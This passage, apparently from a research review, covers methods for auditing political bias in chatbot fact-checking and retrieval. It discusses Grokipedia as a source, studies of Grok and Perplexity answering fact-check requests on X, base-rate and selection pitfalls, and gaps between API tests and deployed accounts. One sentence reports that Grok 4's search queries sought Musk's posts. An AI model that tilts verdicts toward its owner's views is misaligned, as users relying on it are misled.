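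An auditor can test for a separate political preference by checking whether the chatbot still selects more left-leaning pages among sites with the same reliability rating. This test depends on accurate ratings, and rating sources can disagree. Minici and colleagues found that Claude's outlets were slightly less factual than those in Google News according to Media Bias/Fact Check, but more reliable according to a list maintained by Wikipedia's editors. If raters are harsher on one side's outlets, adjusting for their ratings also removes part of the slant that the auditor wants to find.

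#### Polls, past results and media coverage

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) collected results from four search engines and answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in the week before the European Parliament and US presidential elections of 2024. They counted how often parties, politicians or issues appeared in the results, and compared the proportions with polls, previous results and news coverage.

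Before the European election, Google over-mentioned the radical right by 32 percentage points compared with the previous election's results, 30 compared with the polls and 17 compared with media coverage. ChatGPT also over-mentioned the radical right compared with past results and the polls, but not compared with media coverage, so whether it looks biased on this measure depends on the baseline.

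These counts record who is mentioned in the results, regardless of the source or tone. A left-leaning newspaper that runs many critical articles about a radical-right party adds to that party's mentions. The same search results could therefore rate as left-leaning under Yang's method, which scores outlets, and right-leaning under that of Damião and colleagues, which counts mentions.

In the US, Copilot's mix of issues closely resembled that of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Google's was very different, with 83% of its issue mentions on subjects that mattered more to Republican voters. Copilot's resemblance to Bing is consistent with search results shaping its answers, but a cautious model could have produced the same mix without them. The study did not test Copilot without search, and ChatGPT, which had no web access, also lacked Google's strong skew.

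The sample is also small, with 205 chatbot answers in total, 77 of them about the US election. Each chatbot received only four different prompts per election. Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers vary between runs, but not how the chatbot would respond to other questions.

### Grokipedia as a retrieved source

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by xAI's language model. When a chatbot retrieves one of its articles, any slant from that model enters the answer through the retrieved text. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the site launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and later grew to more than six million. It cites a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. That is around 1.4% of Wikipedia's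 total of about 25 million.

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. They collected the latest versions on November 8, 2026, five days after the midterm elections. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that they supported liberals. A biography's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

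For example, Wikipedia plainly reports that Mike DeWine signed an abortion law as governor of Ohio, while Grokipedia begins its sentence about the signing with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier assigned a probability near zero that Wikipedia's sentence came from a supporter of conservatives, and a probability near one that Grokipedia's did.

In an earlier snapshot from February, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, by an average of 0.126. For 590 Democrats, the average difference was 0.001. The November averages for the same politicians were almost identical. For the 1,022 politicians with a score based on their votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), Koch and Posztos fitted the line

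shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

The shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's. It is about +0.18 for a conservative at +0.5 and about −0.05 for a liberal at −0.5. It reaches zero at about −0.3, so Grokipedia's biographies are to the left of Wikipedia's for the most liberal politicians and to the right for everyone else.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates ideological differences without favouring one party. The constant of 0.067 complicates that conclusion because even a politician at the exact centre moves to the right. Their classifier doesn't distinguish sentences that support a position from those that merely describe it, so some of the shift may come from Grokipedia including more about politicians' views. Because the comparison uses Wikipedia as the baseline, it also can't show which encyclopedia is closer to neutral.

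Grokipedia's sources also differ from Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected almost all of Grokipedia's original articles to compare their text and citations with Wikipedia's. Indicator's *grokipedia cites a nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that 6.0% of Grokipedia's citations went to sites that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable or have blacklisted or deprecated, twice the share on Wikipedia. That comparison favors Wikipedia because its editors apply the same list to their own articles. Even so, Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the anti-vaccine site LifeSiteNews 100 times.

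A source like this makes model bias and retrieval bias harder to separate. If Grok retrieves a slanted Grokipedia article, the effect on its answer is retrieval bias as defined here, because it would disappear if an auditor supplied balanced documents. Blocking the site would also fix that answer. But the slant began in a model from the same company, and Grok could appear even-handed in a test with fixed documents while its users still received the slant through search. If ChatGPT retrieves the same article, the resulting retrieval bias comes from another company's model.

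Leaning scores would probably miss the problem. DomainDemo's Twitter data end in 2022, so it has no score for a site launched in 2025. A new score wouldn't help much either, because the site's lean varies with the subject of the article, and a single average would hide the difference between its biographies of liberals and those of conservatives.

Grokipedia may also be a poor source on recent rumours. DiResta and Robertson found no accepted or rejected edits after late April 2026 in a sample of more than 34,000 pages. Archived copies of about 480 pages showed no changes to the text either. If the articles had still not been updated by November, the site could not have debunked any rumour that began during the midterms.

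### Whether the sources changed the verdict

DeVerna and colleagues measured how accurately models with search rated political claims, but they did not break the results down by party. The other studies of citations and search logs did not measure whether chatbots corrected false claims, so none of this research can show that lopsided sources led to lopsided verdicts. Suppose a chatbot cites the Associated Press and CNN when it rejects the Dominion rumour. Replacing them with Fox News and the Wall Street Journal would move the sources' average leaning score to the right, but if all four report that the claim is false, the verdict should stay the same. In Bakke and Heggelund's experiment, searches slanted in opposite directions returned quite different documents, but the totals for each verdict barely changed.

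Two lists of pages with the same average leaning score can lead to different verdicts if only one contains a clear debunking. Triedman and Shmatikov found that a single opposing argument could reverse a model's answer on some questions of opinion, but one page would hardly change an average leaning score.

Larger logs don't by themselves separate the effect of the retrieved pages from the effect of the claims. An auditor might find that chatbots correct fewer claims when the retrieved pages lean right, but claims that bring up right-leaning pages may also be newer or less often debunked. Either difference would lower the correction rate regardless of the pages' leaning.

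Auditors could test the effect of the saved pages directly by removing some of them and asking the model to answer again. They would need to remove pages in groups as well as one at a time. If two pages each contain a full debunking, deleting either one leaves the verdict unchanged, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

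## Evidence from fact-checks requested on X

In most of the studies so far, researchers or fact-checkers chose the claims. On X, users choose them by tagging a chatbot under a post and asking whether the post is true. The chatbot replies in public, which leaves a large record of verdicts on claims that people wanted checked.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two accounts and were mainly about politics, economics and current events. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that a September 2026 revision of the paper gives the number of requests as 1,555,275.

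The people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. In a Bluesky thread about the paper, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Members of both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts, and Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to have a post questioned. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often.

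That last result covers every post that users questioned, true or false, so it doesn't measure a partisan asymmetry in correction rates, which cover only false claims. It also classifies posts by the author's party, which isn't the same as the politics of the claim, since a Republican can post a false rumour about a football transfer.

### Unequal base rates

Suppose 40% of the checked posts from party A and 25% of those from party B are false. Suppose also that a chatbot rates 90% of false posts and 10% of true posts as false, regardless of the author's party.

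| Invented figures | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False posts | 400 | 250 |
| False posts rated false | 360 | 225 |
| True posts rated false | 60 | 75 |
| All posts rated false | 420 (42%) | 300 (30%) |

The chatbot flags party A's posts 12 points more often even though it applies the same standard to both parties. The expected gap is

gap = (h − e) × (a − b)

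where h is the share of false posts rated false, e is the share of true posts rated false, and a and b are the two parties' shares of false posts. Here that is 0.8 × 15 = 12 points.

Counting wrongful flags instead would mislead an auditor in the other direction. A quarter of the flags on party B's posts are mistakes (75 of 300), compared with about 14% of those on party A's (60 of 420). Party B's supporters could correctly complain that flags on their posts are more often wrong, even though the chatbot is even-handed.

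Equal flag rates don't prove fairness either. If the chatbot caught only 60% of party A's false posts, it would flag 240 false posts and 60 true ones, or 30% of the party's posts. This is the same overall rate as for party B, even though the correction rates for false posts would differ by 30 percentage points.

Base rates probably explain at least part of the gap that Renault and colleagues found. They point out that earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters also found more inaccuracy in Republicans' posts. Agreement between the two chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may rely on the same sources. NewsGuard reported that in June 2025 both chatbots confirmed a false claim that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran.

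An auditor would need independent verdicts on a sample of posts from each party to compare how the chatbot rated the false ones. The largest set of human verdicts in this work covers 188 posts. If 50 false posts in that set came from Republicans and 25 from Democrats, and correction rates were near 85%, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more.

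### Which posts users choose

The share of false posts among those checked also depends on which users request checks and which posts they ask about. In another invented case, each party writes 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 are false. Users question 1% of each party's true posts, 5% of party A's false posts and 2% of party B's false posts. The chatbot receives 100 false and 80 true posts from party A, and 40 false and 80 true posts from party B. About 56% of party A's checked posts are false, compared with 33% of party B's, although both parties post falsehoods at the same rate.

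Some users who ask Grok about a post aren't looking for an answer. Wack and Warren randomly sampled 10% of the requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". A language model classified 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some of those users had tagged Grok to mock the poster. If people do this mostly to opponents who have posted something obviously false, these requests add easy corrections to one side's total. Dropping the insincere requests raised the share of posts that Grok rated true only from 51.4% to 53.2%, but Wack and Warren broke their results down by topic and not by party, so the results don't show whether the effect differed between parties.

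The results also depend on whether posts or requests are counted. Of the posts Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. That share falls to 46.9% when every request is counted separately, because posts rated false attracted more requests on average. One party could look much less accurate in a count of requests merely because a few of its false posts went viral.

Community Notes, X's own fact-checking system, adds another round of selection. Volunteers write the notes, and X displays those that contributors with differing views rate as helpful. Since July 2024, other users have been able to request a note. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Request a Note* that users had requested notes on about 2.4 million posts by May 2025. Only 6.3% of those posts received the five requests then needed to alert the top writers, but they attracted 52.6% of all requests.

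Chuai and colleagues analysed 98,685 English posts that had passed this threshold, of which 53.6% received a note. Volunteers were less likely to write notes on political posts than on others, and more likely to write them on Republicans' posts than on Democrats'. They were also more likely to write notes on posts that GPT-4.1 judged more misleading, so the party difference may partly reflect a difference in how misleading each party's posts were.

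The volunteers' choices could affect chatbots because a search of X might return displayed notes as evidence. If false posts by Republicans are more likely to have notes than equally false posts by Democrats, a chatbot will find ready-made corrections for a larger share of the Republicans' false posts. That would be retrieval bias, even if the volunteers were trying to be fair and the model was designed to be fair.

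### Agreement with human fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared the two accounts with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the September revision, which uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, Wack and Warren report 57.9% agreement for Grok 3 and 59.3% between fact-checkers. Grok's shortfall shrank from 9.5 points to 1.4, partly because the fact-checkers in the larger sample agreed with one another less.

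A chatbot that agrees with fact-checkers only as often as they agree with each other could still do considerably better. If at least two of the three fact-checkers chose the same verdict on every post, their pairwise agreement rate of 59.3% implies that all three agreed on about 39% of posts and split two to one on the rest. A chatbot that always gave the majority verdict would then agree with an individual fact-checker about 80% of the time.

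The two chatbots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining 33.8%, at least one must have given no clear true-or-false rating, so hedging accounts for more of their disagreement than direct contradiction does. These posts may be harder than average, since some users probably tag a second chatbot because they doubt the first one's answer.

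In Wack and Warren's comparison of Grok with a Perplexity model, the agreement rate depended heavily on how hedged verdicts were counted. They had the Perplexity model rate the posts behind 600 requests that Grok had answered, 200 for each of Grok's verdicts of true, false and mixed. Excluding posts that Perplexity called mixed or couldn't resolve, it confirmed 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. Across all 600, the two gave the same verdict only 49% of the time, although the sample contained more mixed verdicts than Grok normally gives.

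Community Notes offer a larger but one-sided set of human judgements, because X never displays a note saying that a post is accurate. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that in the first version of the preprint by Renault and colleagues, the chatbots rated as true between 21% and 28% of posts that Community Notes labelled misleading. Some of these conflicts are only apparent, because a note can object to something other than the post's central claim, such as its framing or missing context. Wack and Warren had a language model classify 171 notes displayed on posts that Grok had rated true, and it put 37.4% of them in this category.

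### The X account and the developer interface

Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through xAI's developer API. Rand reports 64% agreement between Grok 4 and fact-checkers, about the same as fact-checkers' agreement with one another and nearly 10 points higher than for the Grok account on X. A difference that large could obscure the partisan asymmetries that most audits look for, so auditors can't assume that API results match what users see on X.

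The Grok account on X and the model reached through the developer interface may have differed in several ways. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so an older model must have answered any of the 100 posts that users had asked about before then. The instructions probably differed too. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) describes the X account as having a deliberately humorous persona, which a developer's prompt need not include. It also describes the account as drawing on live discussions on X, while a model reached through the developer interface may have a different search tool or none.

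The fourth is timing. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok's account took a median of 59 seconds to reply to a request. Among the 968 posts that eventually displayed a Community Note, only 5.7% displayed one before the first request to Grok, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request. A researcher who submits the same post months later with search on gives the model access to notes, news reports and fact-checks that didn't exist when the user asked. The model could score higher without being any better at weighing evidence. Even with search off, a newer model could score higher if its training data included the debunking.

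The comparison therefore shows that deployment can change verdicts, but not which part of the deployment changed them or whether the extra agreement was equal for the two parties' posts. An auditor could investigate by submitting each post to the developer interface within minutes of the request on X, then changing the model version, the instructions and the search setting separately. Even then, the auditor may not know which version X was using. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested several Gemini models through Google's developer interface because it couldn't tell which version people were using in apps.

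### What the record could show about retrieval

Renault and colleagues' main findings are about users and verdicts, not the pages used to reach those verdicts. Grok's replies give only a partial view of those pages. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of the replies named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support at all. Analysing only the named sources would leave out about seven in ten replies, and the named sources may not be typical. The replies also don't show the search queries, which in Grok 4's case revealed that it was searching for Musk's posts.

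Even so, researchers could compare the sources two chatbots gave for the same post. If Grok and Perplexity disagreed mostly when they named different sources, retrieval would be a plausible cause. If they often disagreed while citing the same article, the models probably interpreted it differently. Wack and Warren asked Perplexity to list up to three sources for each of its 600 judgements. At its overall citation rate, Grok would have named a source for only about 180 of them. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, found that Grok still relied on mainstream sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters, but that finding comes from a tracker of the most-questioned posts, which probably had more news coverage than most.

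The timestamps could be more useful than the links, because requests about a popular post continue for hours or days. Fact-checks and notes appear during that time, while the model and its instructions usually stay the same. An auditor could compare Grok's answers about one post before and after its first displayed note. Wack and Warren's sample contains 913 posts whose first displayed note came after the first request, but many of them probably attracted too few requests for this comparison.

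Some answers would change even without a note. Grok called the same post true in one reply and false in another for 233 posts, at least 5% of those with more than one definite verdict. The auditor would therefore need a comparison group of similar posts that never displayed a note, with Grok's verdicts tracked over the same number of hours. If the share of "false" verdicts rose by 20 percentage points after a note appeared and by 5 points over the same period on posts without one, the estimated effect of the new evidence would be 15 points. Repeating the calculation for each party's false posts would show whether Grok responds more to corrections of one party than the other. The dates of the notes would show which party's posts take longer to receive them.

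The estimate would still include the effects of news articles published at the same time as the note, and users who have seen a note may ask different questions. Bobek and colleagues offer some evidence against reverse causation. They studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, 17.8% of which were requests for verification. They found that Grok usually replied before a helpful note appeared and that its involvement didn't predict later correction activity.

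Over longer periods, however, Grok may reduce the supply of notes. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found in a working paper that note requests, active contributors and new notes all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X. If that decline was steeper for one party's posts, the evidence available to chatbots would have become less balanced even without a change in the search engine's ranking rules.
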